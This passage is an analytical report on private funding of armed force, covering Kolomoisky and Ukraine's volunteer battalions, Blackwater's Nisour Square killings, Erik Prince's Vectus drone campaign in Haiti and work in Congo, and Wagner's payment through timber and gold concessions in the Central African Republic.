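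Kolomoisky's link to the Dnipro battalions is the best documented. Puglisi names him as the funder of two police battalions, Dnipro-1 and Dnipro-2. Bukkvoll traces Dnipro-1 to a local regiment that its commander, Yurii Bereza, formed with the regional authorities to put roadblocks on the border with Donetsk. Hunter repeats an estimate that Kolomoisky helped to fund eight to ten battalions. The evidence is thinner for the far-right units Azov and Right Sector. Russia Matters says only that he "reportedly" financed them. These claims are hard to check because many battalions deliberately kept few records. A reputation for paying everyone may also have suited Kolomoisky, who as governor wanted separatists to fear him.

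Kolomoisky paid for Dnipro-1 but was not at the top of its chain of command. In August 2014 Bereza opposed a plan to attack the town of Ilovaisk and said he would go only on a direct order from the interior minister. When the order came, he felt he could not refuse, but he let his men choose whether to follow him, and twelve left. Fighters from Dnipro-1 and other units told Hunter that Dnipro-1 was a volunteer battalion, not a private army, and that its members fought out of patriotism.

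### Armed men at the oil companies

Kolomoisky also had long-standing business with the state. He informally controlled UkrTransNafta, the state oil pipeline company, through its chief executive, Oleksandr Lazorko. His Privat Group owned 43 percent of Ukrnafta, the country's largest oil producer. According to *Anti-Corruption Tide Sweeping Across Ukraine*, these positions gave companies linked to him access to cheap fuel. The state owned just over half of Ukrnafta, but a shareholders' meeting needed 60 percent of the shares to be present, so Privat could block any decision by staying away.

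On 19 March 2015 parliament lowered that threshold, and at about the same time Lazorko lost his job. That night armed and masked men entered UkrTransNafta's offices in Kyiv, and Kolomoisky turned up and swore at the reporters outside. A few days later armed men occupied Ukrnafta's headquarters. RANE's *Ukrainian Oligarch Signals Compromise With Kiev* (2015) says President Petro Poroshenko ordered the security forces to disarm the gunmen, but the forces did not confront them. The standoff ended peacefully on 24 March. The next day Poroshenko removed Kolomoisky as governor, officially by accepting his resignation, then appeared beside him in public and called him a patriot.

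It is still unclear who the gunmen were. Hunter writes that about fifty men in fatigues arrived at UkrTransNafta in bulletproof trucks and said they belonged to the Dnipro Battalion, but that Kolomoisky later described them as private security guards. Resneck (2015) writes in *Oligarchs' mighty miltias* that Kolomoisky returned with members of his militias three days after the first visit. bne IntelliNews' *Poroshenko fires Kolomoisky as governor of Dnipropetrovsk* gives both versions. Some Dnipro fighters may well have taken part, perhaps as hired guards, but there is no good evidence that the battalion came as a unit. Avakov responded by giving private security companies 24 hours to hand in their weapons. Calling the men guards suited him too, because Dnipro-1 was a police unit under his ministry and its presence would have amounted to mutiny.

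According to *Anti-Corruption Tide Sweeping Across Ukraine*, Kolomoisky had threatened to bring his militias from the war zone to Kyiv. None came. By then Bereza was a member of parliament for the prime minister's party. The regular army had also recovered and now supplied most of the roughly 65,000 personnel in the east, so Kyiv no longer depended on a few hundred men from Dnipro. According to an assessment in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's latest challenge*, published the day before his dismissal, Kolomoisky lacked the resources to beat everyone else at once. Poroshenko was not in a strong position either, since he had failed to get his own security forces to disarm some fifty men in the capital.

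### How Kyiv absorbed the battalions

By the time of that confrontation, the government was already bringing the battalions under control. The battle of Ilovaisk had shown the limits of private funding. Russian regular troops with modern armour and artillery joined the fighting and routed Ukrainian forces, including several volunteer battalions armed mostly with light weapons. The battalions also coordinated badly. Azov decided on its own to return to Mariupol during the battle, and almost half of another battalion, Mirotvorets, had quit before the battle began.

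In November 2014 the defence minister, Stepan Poltorak, ordered the territorial battalions to join the ministry's regular structure or disband. The interior ministry moved its units into the police and the National Guard. The process continued after the ceasefire of February 2015.

Most battalions complied, partly because the state could now offer more than donors could. It had heavy weapons, and fighters with legal status could claim veterans' benefits. On 1 February 2015 the government promised double pay and about €40 for every day in the combat zone. A full month there would have earned a fighter about €1,200, more than four times what Dnipro had paid the previous summer, though the state did not always pay volunteers what it had promised. Donations were shrinking along with the economy. Aliyev (2018), in *Bewaffnete Freiwilligenbataillone*, points out that the founders of five leading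 battalions, including Azov, Donbas and Dnipro-1, had won seats in parliament, which gave them influence and immunity from prosecution.

Avakov disbanded the Shakhtarsk battalion after investigators accused fifty of its members of looting and vandalism. A court later sentenced twelve former members of the Tornado battalion to between eight and eleven years in prison.

Some commanders resisted. In January 2015 Semenchenko led his men in a demonstration outside parliament because the authorities were slow to send them back to the front, and three days later they got their orders. The next month he and Dmytro Yarosh, the leader of Right Sector, announced a separate general staff for the volunteers. Puglisi reports that 17 battalion commanders supported it, but others objected that it would disrupt the chain of command, and the plan failed. Right Sector refused to join the regular forces, and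 in July 2015 its men fought a gun battle with police and a local politician's guards that left three people dead.

Clashes like that were rare, because most of the volunteers had gone to war to defend Ukraine and knew that fighting its government would help Russia. One commander who had grave doubts about Kyiv's leaders told Bukkvoll, "I just could not go against my own government." Few of the men would have followed either Kolomoisky or their own commanders against the state.

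### Did private money save the state?

Anton Gerashchenko, an adviser to the interior ministry in 2014, believed that without the volunteers the front line would have run along the Dnipro River, far west of Donbas. Officers, fighters and a journalist told Hunter that without the battalions Ukraine would probably have lost Mariupol, Kharkiv and perhaps Dnipro. Most of these witnesses had reason to praise the battalions, but events in Mariupol support their view. The Azov and Dnipro battalions retook the city in June 2014 after regular units, by Gerashchenko's account, refused to attack it. Bukkvoll concludes that the battalions contributed significantly to saving Ukraine's sovereignty.

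This is good evidence for the volunteers but weaker evidence for their rich sponsors. According to a chapter published by E-International Relations, Kolomoisky and his deputies stopped the separatist advance at Dnipropetrovsk. They probably helped, because the region had an energetic government when much of the state was paralysed. But Kharkiv, which had no billionaire governor, also stayed under Kyiv's control after police special forces cleared separatists from its main government building in April. Much of the battalions' support also came from people who gave a few dollars or a box of food.

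Other writers thought the battalions had themselves become a danger. Hunter argues that large donors sometimes had more influence over them than the government did. In *Ukraine's Volunteer Militias May Have Saved the Country, Now They Threaten It*, Kimberly Marten and Oliker describe how armed protesters from the battalions forced the government to ban coal imports from separatist territory in 2017. But the protest did not obviously serve a tycoon, and many battalion leaders were hostile to tycoons. The Moscow Times (2015) reported that some wanted the government to oust the oligarchs who controlled much of the economy. Puglisi found the rumours about which oligarch backed which battalion too contradictory to map.

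The battalions' own politics were therefore probably a greater risk to the government than their sponsors' orders. Kolomoisky gained some leverage from his role in the war, since Poroshenko treated him gently even while dismissing him. But his gunmen's occupation of two office buildings lasted only a few days and lost him the governorship.

Azov became a regiment of the National Guard and kept its own recruitment and training. It defended Mariupol against Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, surrendered after a long siege, and later re-formed as a brigade. Aidar became an army assault battalion. Part of Right Sector's force joined the army only after the 2022 invasion.

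The government nationalised Kolomoisky's bank, PrivatBank, in 2016, and he has been in custody since 2023. In August 2026, according to Економічна правда's *Привласнення мільярдів Приватбанку*, prosecutors sent a court an indictment accusing him and former bank employees of taking more than 9.2 billion hryvnias (about $250 million at 2023 rates) from the bank. In November the anti-corruption court refused his lawyers' request to close the case. h.ua's *Коломойський доставлений до ВАКС у справі про 9,2 млрд грн ПриватБанку* (2026) reports that investigators say the alleged scheme took place between January and March 2015, when he was still governor.

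## Force sold to governments: Blackwater and Erik Prince's later companies

In Ukraine in 2014, private donors helped to pay for battalions that belonged to the state. The American businessman Erik Prince has built his career on the opposite arrangement, in which governments pay and his companies supply the armed men. A government can authorize these men to use force, while Frick's lawyers and Simon Mann's investors could only hope for such permission, but governments have often found supervising the men much harder than authorizing them.

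### From a shooting range to a guard force

Prince's father, Edgar, made car parts in Michigan. He died in 1995, and the next year the family sold his company for about $1.35 billion. Prince, then 27, left the Navy SEALs, the US Navy's special forces, and spent several million dollars on a training ground in the swamps of North Carolina. Peat darkens the water there, which gave Blackwater its name. The site opened in 1998 and rented its shooting ranges to police teams and military units.

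Blackwater grew because of terrorism and war. After al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in 2000, the Navy hired the company to teach sailors how to protect their ships, under a contract worth about $35 million. In 2002 the CIA paid it $5.4 million for about 20 guards at the agency's Kabul station for six months. In August 2003 Blackwater received a no-bid contract worth at least $21 million to protect Paul Bremer, the American administrator of occupied Iraq. A House of Representatives committee later found that the company's federal contracts had risen from less than $1 million in 2001 to almost $600 million in 2006. Prince told the committee that about 90 percent of Blackwater's revenue came from the federal government.

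Prince used his inheritance to buy Blackwater's land and shooting ranges, but American taxpayers paid for its armed force. The company's biggest customer was the State Department, which had far too few security agents to protect diplomats in a war. Between 2004 and 2006 the department paid Blackwater $832 million for guards. By 2007 the company had roughly 1,000 people in Iraq, most of them Americans, along with armoured cars and small helicopters.

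Blackwater charged up to $1,222 a day for a guard, or about $445,000 a year. Critics still repeat the House committee staff's misleading estimate that this was more than six times the cost of a comparable soldier. The estimate leaves out what the army spends to train soldiers, supply them and keep them on the payroll between wars. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office found that a private guard force cost about the same as an army unit doing similar work. Private guards appealed to the State Department mainly because it could have them at once and stop paying for them later.

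### Who gave the orders in Iraq

The formal chain of command was short. The embassy's regional security officer, a State Department official, approved diplomats' journeys and supervised the guards. Blackwater's managers assigned the teams, and a team leader ran each convoy. The American general in charge of the war had no authority over them. Iraqi courts had no authority over the contractors because the occupation authority had exempted them from Iraqi law. It was unclear whether American courts could try guards who worked for the State Department.

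The State Department had only a few dozen security agents in Iraq to oversee its security contractors. In August 2007 one of its investigators, Jean Richter, went to Baghdad to review Blackwater's contract. By Richter's account, the company's project manager threatened to kill him and said that nobody would do anything about it. Embassy officials sided with the company and told the investigators to leave. Richter warned his superiors that the contractors had in effect taken charge of the officials who were supposed to supervise them.

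Embassy staff could hardly travel without Blackwater, so they had little reason to challenge it. They also cared most about their safety, and nobody under the company's protection in Iraq was killed, while about 30 of its own men died. Its convoys drove fast, forced other cars off the road and shot at vehicles that came too close. The House committee counted 195 shootings between 2005 and September 2007, and Blackwater's guards fired first in more than 80 percent of them. Some of these were probably warning shots at cars that might have carried bombs. But the committee took the figures from the company's own reports, which may have left incidents out.

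Blackwater's guards protected diplomats, as the State Department paid them to do, but they undermined the US government's larger aim of getting Iraqis to trust the Americans and the new Iraqi government. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said that the guards' methods worked against this aim.

Attacks on the guards could also draw the US military into battles it had not planned. On 31 March 2004, insurgents in Fallujah killed four Blackwater men who were escorting trucks for a catering company, and a crowd hung two of the bodies from a bridge. Marine commanders wanted to respond slowly, but Washington ordered them to attack the city. Hundreds of Iraqis died in the battle that followed.

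### Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007 a car bomb exploded near a compound in Baghdad where Blackwater guards were protecting an American official. A second Blackwater team, with the call sign Raven 23, drove to Nisour Square, a busy roundabout, to hold back traffic. It had 19 men in four armoured vehicles. According to prosecutors, the team's leader took it there against orders from the company's operations centre.

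A white Kia kept moving toward the convoy. Ahmed al-Rubaie, a medical student, was driving, and his mother, Mahassin Kadhum, a doctor, sat beside him. A bullet killed him, the car rolled on, and the guards fired machine guns and grenades at it until it burned with his mother inside. They kept shooting at cars trying to turn around and at people running away. One of the dead, Ali Kinani, was nine years old. Iraqi investigators counted 17 dead and about 20 wounded.

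Blackwater said the guards had acted lawfully in response to an attack. The guards reported incoming fire, and one of their vehicles was damaged and had to be towed. But American soldiers who arrived soon afterwards found no sign that anyone else had fired, and some members of Raven 23 later testified against their colleagues. The FBI concluded that at least 14 of the 17 killings were unjustified, so American court papers often give the number of deaths as 14.

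The State Department nearly ruined the prosecution before it began, when its investigators questioned the guards within hours and promised not to use their answers in a criminal case. In December 2008 prosecutors charged five of the guards, and a sixth, Jeremy Ridgeway, pleaded guilty to manslaughter. A year later a federal judge dismissed the charges against the five because prosecutors had relied on the protected statements. An appeals court revived the case in 2011, and prosecutors then dropped it against one of the men.

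About 30 Iraqis travelled to Washington to testify at the trial in 2014. The jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murdering the driver of the Kia, and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of voluntary manslaughter. Slatten got a life sentence and the others 30 years each. In 2017 the appeals court ordered a new trial for Slatten, because his jury had not heard that another guard had claimed he fired first. It also ruled that the 30-year sentences were far too harsh. The sentences were based on a law against committing violent crimes with machine guns, and the men had carried theirs as part of a government job. Slatten's second trial ended without a verdict, but a third jury convicted him and he again received a life sentence. The other three got new sentences of between 12 and 15 years.

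On 22 December 2020 President Donald Trump pardoned all four guards. None had served much more than six years after the 2014 verdict. No Blackwater executive had faced charges over the shooting.

Blackwater lost business. Iraq refused it a licence in 2009, and the State Department gave its Baghdad work to a competitor, Triple Canopy, which reportedly hired many of the same guards. Prince renamed the company and, according to StratNews Global, sold it in 2010. It continued to win government contracts under new names and owners.

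### Four ventures between Blackwater and Vectus

Prince moved to Abu Dhabi in 2010. In 2011 The New York Times reported that the United Arab Emirates was paying a company called Reflex Responses $529 million to create a battalion of 800 foreign soldiers, many of them Colombian, who might have to guard pipelines or put down a revolt. The newspaper described Prince as the organiser, but Emiratis owned most of the company and his exact role remains disputed. The force continued after his involvement ended, and in 2015 the Emirates sent several hundred Latin American soldiers from the programme to fight in Yemen.

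The Emirates also paid for a maritime police force in Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia, to attack pirate bases on land. Private trainers, many of them South African, planned to build it up to about 1,000 men. In 2012 UN monitors called the project a brazen violation of Somalia's arms embargo and linked it to Prince, whose spokesman had said he had no financial role. A recruit shot a trainer dead that April, and the foreign company soon left, but the force survived on Emirati money. In December 2012 it freed 22 sailors whom pirates had held for almost three years.

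In 2017 Prince proposed that the United States hand much of the Afghan war to contractors. About 5,500 of them would live and fight with Afghan battalions, supported by 90 private aircraft, for less than $10 billion a year, a fraction of what the war was costing. He cited as a model the East India Company, whose rule had ended after its own soldiers revolted. Some of Trump's advisers were interested, but the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, opposed the plan, the Afghan government publicly rejected it, and no one funded it.

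The most serious allegation against Prince concerns Libya. UN investigators reported in 2021 that he had offered Khalifa Haftar, a commander trying to capture Tripoli, an $80 million package of helicopters, boats and a team to find and kill Haftar's enemies. A team of about 20 foreigners arrived in Benghazi in June 2019. Haftar was unhappy with the aircraft they brought, and within days the team fled to Malta in two small boats. The investigators said Prince had helped evade the arms embargo on Libya. He denied any part in the operation and said he had never met Haftar.

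The Gulf-funded units lasted because a rich government kept paying for them after the original contractors left. But Prince's newest company, Vectus Global, has customers in Haiti and Congo that are short of both money and reliable soldiers.

### Explosive drones in Haiti

After the murder of President Jovenel Moïse in 2021, Haiti's gangs became much stronger. In 2024 they united, emptied prisons and burned police stations, and by mid-2025 they held around 90 percent of the capital, Port-au-Prince. An international police mission led by Kenya never reached half of its planned 2,500 members. The prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, set up a special unit called the Task Force and hired Vectus to work with it.

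The Task Force began attacking gangs with explosive drones on 1 March 2025. Its pilots fly FPV drones into people, cars and buildings. Contractors also fly helicopters and have fired on gangs from them. According to Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026), the Task Force includes nearly 200 foreigners, who spend most of their time in a hotel in central Port-au-Prince that no longer takes guests.

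Reports differ on the terms of the deal. Coto (2025), in *Gang violence in Haiti is so bad*, described nearly 200 personnel and a one-year agreement, while Particle.news' *Prince's Vectus Global Secures 10-Year Haiti Deal to Fight Gangs* gives a term of ten years and several hundred contractors, with snipers, helicopters and boats. Both may be right, if the first year was the opening stage of a longer contract. According to Ackerson's *Haiti's Vectus Gamble*, Vectus is also supposed to design and run a customs programme once the country is safer. Helping to collect taxes would make the company much harder for the government to dismiss than if it only provided security.

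The US government has deliberately limited its part in Haiti. The State Department said in 2025 that it was not paying Prince (WLRN, 2025), but it licensed Vectus to export its services there. *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince's security firm* (Morland, 2026) reports that a department official said the US government had no oversight of the company's operations in Haiti. That same month, July 2026, an American colonel told Congress that the Task Force was "a tremendous partner" and would soon place an officer in the headquarters of the Gang Suppression Force, the UN-backed mission that replaced the Kenyan-led one. The State Department had an official in Baghdad whose job was to supervise Blackwater, but it has not taken responsibility for Vectus's work in Haiti or its results.

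### Counting the strikes and the dead

The published figures for drone strikes look impossible to reconcile. Human Rights Watch (2026) mapped 141 operations up to 21 January 2026. Nine months later, in *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs*, CNN reporters Paton Walsh and Hu (2026) gave a total of more than 2,000 strikes.

CNN's later publication date explains only a little of the difference. Human Rights Watch's count averages about three operations a week, and even at twice that pace the total would have been under 400 by the time CNN published. The two numbers almost certainly measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted only operations in the West Department, which contains the capital, that organisations working in Haiti had reported. One operation can involve many drones. The deadliest killed 57 people, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces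 killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026), a toll that would be extraordinary for a single small drone. CNN's total probably counts every drone that exploded, including those that hit empty buildings or that no outside organisation heard about.

This also casts doubt on Il Post's comparison with Ukraine. Il Post divides the deaths by the number of operations, gets almost nine deaths per drone, and notes that a similar drone in Ukraine usually kills one person. Haiti's crowded streets must make some difference, but if most operations used several drones, the true figure per drone is much lower.

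The death toll comes from the same data. *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (Sullivan et al., 2026) reprints the main findings: drones killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738 between March 2025 and January 2026. The dead included 17 children, as well as 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to any criminal group. These deaths cannot all be attributed to Vectus employees, because Haitian police also belong to the Task Force and nobody outside it knows who flew which drone.

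The UN had attributed 547 deaths to drones by 20 September 2025. If its figures are comparable with the later ones, drone deaths rose from about 19 a week before that date to about 40 a week over the next four months.

Sixty civilian deaths out of 1,243 is about 5 percent, a remarkably low share for explosives in crowded slums, and it is probably too low. Outsiders can rarely check who the dead were in a neighbourhood that a gang controls, and it is easy to list a young man killed near gunmen as one of them. The UN found that 24 percent of the people killed or injured in all security operations in the first quarter of 2026, including ground raids, had no connection with gangs. It counted 69 ordinary residents among the victims of drones in those three months. (Sullivan and colleagues mistake this figure for the toll of a single attack on a gang leader's house.) Relatives of the dead and gang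 members have told Il Post that drones have killed hundreds of civilians. Gang members have an obvious reason to say so, but the figure isn't absurd.

Sources disagree on the death toll of even a single well-known strike. On 20 September 2025 a drone exploded in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood, where a gang was handing out gifts to children. Peoples Dispatch (2026) quoted findings that it killed ten people from outside the gang, including nine children aged three to twelve. The UN human rights office recorded four dead children. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, reported 15 civilian deaths, including eight children, and dated the strike to 23 September. IntelliNews reported that five months after the strike there was still no sign that the authorities had investigated the drone killings.

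### What Haiti has got for it

Prince argues that the campaign has saved the police. He told Paton Walsh and Hu that gangs used to ambush and burn a police truck every week, and that drones and quicker air support have stopped these attacks. He thinks wars are won by removing large numbers of enemy fighters, not just their leaders, and he said of the gangs that "the best place for them is in the ground." No independent count of lost trucks supports his figure, but drones plainly let a small police force hit gunmen it could not reach on foot.

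There is better evidence that the gangs have stopped advancing in the capital. In September 2026 the UN said that security operations had helped halt their expansion in Port-au-Prince and had cleared some areas, including parts of downtown. The Task Force probably deserves much of the credit, since the Kenyan-led mission was weak and the first troops of its replacement arrived only in the spring of 2026. It is harder to say who drove the gangs out of several central districts that autumn, because soldiers from El Salvador arrived in late October with explosive drones of their own.

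In Kenscoff, in the hills south of the capital, a clergyman told Il Post that drones had helped the police capture a valuable checkpoint. Asked whether drones could do good, he nodded with resignation. Drones can force gunmen off a street, but people then have to hold it, and he doubted that the police and soldiers had enough people to hold the districts they had recently taken.

The campaign has not met its main goals. Prince had hoped to open the major roads within about a year, so people could drive between Port-au-Prince and Cap-Haïtien, the main city in the north. In October 2026 gangs still had checkpoints along the route. International flights to the capital remained suspended, and the government had postponed December's general election indefinitely. On 23 August gangs attacked Kenscoff and killed at least 47 people, five of them children, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. The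 attack was apparently meant to pressure the Task Force.

The gangs have also adapted. By March 2026, a year into the campaign, the Global Initiative found that drones had forced gang leaders to keep moving and made daylight attacks riskier, but had not killed any major leader. Leaders had dug shelters and surrounded themselves with civilians. Gangs have spread into farming areas outside the capital, displacing tens of thousands more people, and have forced far more children to join. The UN children's agency estimates that between 30 and 50 percent of gang members are minors, and a police commander told CNN that gangs leave the youngest behind to fight when they retreat. This is a serious problem for Prince's plan for winning, because his drones are most likely to kill the fighters whom gangs can most easily replace.

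So far Haiti has gained time in the capital, but a great many people have been killed in the process. The extra time may still matter to people who had watched the gangs take one district after another, and many residents of Port-au-Prince have welcomed the strikes. To use that time, the government needs police, courts and an election, which Vectus cannot supply.

### Air defence as a service

Prince is now also selling protection against drones. On 21 August 2026, he launched Vectus Air Defense Systems with Swarmer, a company whose software lets drones work together (Demarest, *Vectus, led by Erik Prince, pitches air defense as a service*, 2026). Swarmer owns 20 percent of Vectus, according to a company announcement (Isenberg Institute of Strategic Satire, *Erik Prince and Swarmer Announce Formation of Vectus Air Defense Systems*, 2026). Customers would pay Vectus to defend sites such as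 power stations instead of buying and running the equipment themselves.

A month later, Prince said he intended to buy at least 40 mobile systems from Swarmer in the first year of production and at least 80 in the second, according to the Isenberg Institute of Strategic Satire's *Swarmer Signs MOU With Vectus Air Defense Systems* (2026). This was a memorandum of understanding, so it shows what the partners hope to sell but doesn't show that anyone has ordered it. Almost everywhere, a private company would also need a government's permission to shoot down aircraft.

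### Congo: from mining taxes to the front line

Prince's work in the Democratic Republic of Congo began with an agreement to help the government secure its minerals and collect more tax revenue from an industry full of smuggling and corruption, according to Reuters' *Trump supporter Prince reaches deal with Congo to help secure mineral wealth* (2025). He reached the deal with the finance ministry before January 2025, when M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, began an offensive that captured the two largest cities in the east.

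Progressive International's *The Congo as a Site of Capital Accumulation* (2026) puts the contract at roughly $700 million over five years and alleges that it had a secret military part, covering advice to the army, drones and the recruitment of foreign fighters. Progressive International is a left-wing campaign group that opposes Prince's presence in Congo. The price needs better confirmation, but the military work is no longer in doubt.

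In December 2025 M23 rebels briefly seized Uvira, a city on the border with Burundi, then withdrew under American pressure. Four people briefed on the mission told Reuters that Prince sent men and drones to help the army secure the city (*Trump ally Prince sent men, drones to help Congo's army*, The Daily Herald). The New Arab's *Israeli trainers and 'Blackwater' played a key role in Congo army's capture* (2026) adds that Israeli advisers took part in the campaign. This was the first known frontline deployment of Prince's men in Congo, and they afterwards returned to their work on mining revenue. Prince's spokesperson declined to comment. The State Department said it had no contracts with him, but a senior Congolese security official expected the rebels to avoid a fight with men linked to the United States.

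On 17 September 2026, a Vectus team travelling with Congolese soldiers was ambushed in South Kivu, the province that includes Uvira. About 20 people were killed or wounded, according to allAfrica's *American Mercenaries Ambushed in Eastern DR Congo, 20 Dead or Wounded* (2026). The dead included at least seven Congolese and a former member of New Zealand's special forces. Tim Kennedy, a former American special forces soldier and mixed martial arts fighter, was shot three times in the leg.

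Меркулов (2026), in *Американская ЧВК Blackwater несет потери на востоке ДР Конго*, adds that a person close to Prince partly blamed the Congolese army, because reinforcements never came. He also repeats a New York Times report that several Colombian contractors had died in the same area earlier that month. Меркулов writes for a Russian state newspaper, which has an interest in reporting an American company's troubles, but he attributes these details to American and British reporters. The complaint about reinforcements is believable. Hired specialists have long had this difficulty, because a government hires them when its own army is weak, and they then have to depend on that army when they get into trouble.

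The losses don't seem to have ended the relationship. Three weeks after the ambush, Africa Intelligence's *Erik Prince secures $65m contract for maintenance of army aircraft* (2026) reported a deal for Prince to support the Congolese army's aircraft, although its summary describes the two sides as still in talks.

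## Force paid for with mining rights: Wagner and Africa Corps

Wagner, the Russian company that had fought for the separatists in Donbas, also worked for governments with little cash. They paid it partly in mining and logging rights, whereas Erik Prince's customers mostly pay him in money. Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, behaved like the owner of a private army, though the Russian state paid most of its costs.

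### Who paid for Wagner

Prigozhin spent most of the 1980s in prison, sold hot dogs in St Petersburg, and later ran restaurants where Vladimir Putin entertained foreign guests. His company Concord then won contracts to feed schoolchildren and soldiers. Until September 2022 he denied having anything to do with Wagner, and the Kremlin denied it too. But Wagner's first field commander, Dmitry Utkin, had been a special forces officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and the group's main training camp stood next to a GRU base.

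Putin dropped the denials on 27 June 2023, three days after Wagner called off a march toward Moscow. MEMRI (2023), an American institute that translates foreign media, quotes him as saying that Wagner "got all its funding from us". The state spent 86.3 billion roubles, about $1 billion, on Wagner's pay and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023. Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* reports a further 110.2 billion for insurance, presumably in large part for the dead and wounded. According to TASS's *Putin says Wagner group fully financed by Russian government*, Concord also received 80 billion roubles ($940 million) in one year to feed the army.

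Putin had a motive to exaggerate, because he wanted Wagner's fighters to see themselves as the state's men and not Prigozhin's. But he was also admitting responsibility for a force that many governments accused of war crimes, so he probably didn't invent the payments. The figures cover an unusual year, in which Wagner sent tens of thousands of convicts to fight in Ukraine, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a few thousand men in Africa. Concord's army contracts were worth almost as much as Wagner's entire payroll, so even if Prigozhin subsidised Wagner from his catering profits, much of that money had also come from the state.

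Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the British defence institute RUSI, reached a similar conclusion in *Wagner's March on Moscow Left Unresolved Challenges in its Wake*. He wrote that most of Wagner's money and equipment came from the GRU, whose officers also used Wagner units as cover. One GRU brigade arranged weapons transfers to Wagner in Ukraine, and the justice ministry let the group recruit in prisons. Watling thought it was a mistake to treat Wagner and the state as opposing sides. But he noted that Wagner used its African concessions to fund operations, which is hard to reconcile with Putin's claim that the state had paid for everything.

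Wagner was private mainly in its management. The state provided most of the money and weapons, along with permission to operate. Prigozhin owned the companies and chose the commanders, and many of the men were loyal to him. He had the most independence in Africa, where Wagner could earn income that did not pass through Moscow.

### How the Central African Republic paid

Prigozhin had tried the idea in Syria, where one of his companies was to receive a quarter of the output of oil and gas fields that Wagner recaptured from Islamic State. He had much more freedom in the Central African Republic, a poor country with a lot of gold and diamonds.

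Armed groups controlled more than 80 percent of the Central African Republic for most of the decade after a rebellion began there in 2012, according to *Malicious Markets* (Dukhan and de Koning, 2026). In early 2018 President Faustin-Archange Touadéra asked Russia for help, and within weeks Wagner had a permanent base in the capital, Bangui. Its men guarded the president and trained his soldiers. Over the next three years its representatives studied who controlled the mines, the roads and the armed groups, and which officials had influence.

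Companies linked to Prigozhin arrived at about the same time and got permits to look for gold and diamonds. The most valuable site was Ndassima, a gold deposit in the centre of the country. The government took the licence from Axmin, a Canadian company, and gave it to Midas Ressources, a firm in Wagner's network. Rebels still controlled the area, so the licence was worth little until they were driven out.

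Wagner got its chance when a rebel coalition advanced on Bangui around the December 2020 election. Russian fighters, the national army and Rwandan troops pushed the rebels back, and in early 2021 the army and Wagner launched a campaign across the country. They also used local militias and former rebels, whom people called "Black Russians".

The clearest record of a payment concerns timber. allAfrica's *Wood for War* (2026) describes a company called Bois Rouge, which was nominally run by a Central African but appeared under "Russia" at a forestry forum in Shanghai. On 9 February 2021, in the middle of the campaign, the government gave the company a permit for 186,596 hectares of forest, an area larger than Greater London, although it had never cut down a tree. Officials approved its management plan in less than three months and suspended its rent and export tax. The US Treasury found that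 the concession was payment for Wagner's services, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie.

Bois Rouge built its sawmill in Boda, a town that Wagner and government troops had recently cleared of rebels. Trucks took the wood to a military base in Bangui and then through Cameroon to the port of Douala. The government thus paid for soldiers without cash, by giving up taxes and rent it might have collected later, so the cost never appeared in a defence budget.

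Timber earned very little. Exports peaked in 2023 at 5,810 cubic metres worth $1.37 million, which would have paid about forty Russian fighters for a year at Wagner's usual wages. The company changed its name, but the United States and Britain sanctioned it anyway, and port officials in Douala held up its cargo. New front companies continued the exports for a while, but Dukhan and de Koning think Wagner's network has now given up logging.

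### What the gold is worth

Gold has been far more profitable. Dukhan and de Koning value Wagner's illegally mined gold in the country at at least $180 million a year and call it the group's main war revenue. Their wider study draws on interviews, fieldwork between 2022 and early 2025, mining permits, trade data and satellite images. GI-TOC (2026), the research group that published the study, gives a looser figure of "hundreds of millions of dollars" in its press release. The lower figure is safer, but even that can't be checked against Wagner's accounts or customs records, since most of the gold probably leaves the country illegally on military cargo planes.

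Such estimates can depend heavily on which price is used. In the timber trade, campaigners valued 465 cubic metres of wood that went to a Danish company at €3.4 million, or more than €7,000 per cubic metre, using European retail prices. Export figures for 2023 work out at about $236 per cubic metre. The price of gold changes far less between the mine and the final buyer, but $180 million still isn't profit, because Wagner has to pay for fuel, machinery, guards and the exporters linked to the United Arab Emirates who launder part of the gold.

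*The Blood Gold Report*, which campaigners published in December 2023, gives a much larger figure of $2.5 billion. This is what Russia supposedly earned from gold across Africa, including Sudan, in almost two years of full-scale war in Ukraine. People often misquote it as Wagner's income from one country.

When the United States sanctioned Midas and another Wagner company, Diamville, in June 2023, S&P Global reported that African mines supplied some of the money for Wagner's operations in Ukraine. If so, the share must have been small, because even $180 million is less than a fifth of what the state spent on Wagner's pay and bonuses in the year before. But it would easily cover wages for the 1,500 to 2,000 men that outside observers usually estimate Wagner has in the Central African Republic.

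Sanctions have also hurt the gold business much less than the timber business. A year's gold output at that value weighs at most three tonnes and would fit on one cargo plane, whereas logs have to travel by truck to a foreign port with paperwork that officials can inspect.

### A cash fee in Mali and a retreat from Mozambique

In September 2021, Reuters reported that Mali's military government was negotiating to pay Wagner about $10.8 million a month for around 1,000 men, or more than $10,000 per man. Wagner arrived at the end of the year. The government has always called the Russians instructors and has never published a contract.

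Mali probably did not keep paying the full fee. According to The Sentry's *Doubling Down* (2026), an investigation based partly on sources in the Malian army, the country's intelligence agency handled payments to Wagner in 2022, but for most of the deployment the money seems to have come directly from Moscow. Andrey Ivanov, one of Wagner's senior men, tried to negotiate access to gold mines but failed. Mali's big mines already had foreign owners who paid taxes, so the government probably had more to lose by handing them over than Touadéra had at Ndassima, which rebels controlled.

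Wagner's stay in Mozambique was too short to justify paying it. In September 2019 it sent about 200 men to Cabo Delgado, a northern province with huge gas reserves and an Islamist insurgency. It had reportedly underbid South African competitors, but its men had little experience of dense bush and got on badly with the Mozambican soldiers. Insurgents killed at least seven Wagner men in ambushes that October, and the group pulled back from the front within months. The government hired a South African company with helicopters instead, but regained control of the main towns only after Rwanda sent regular troops in 2021.

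### Moura and Tinzaouaten

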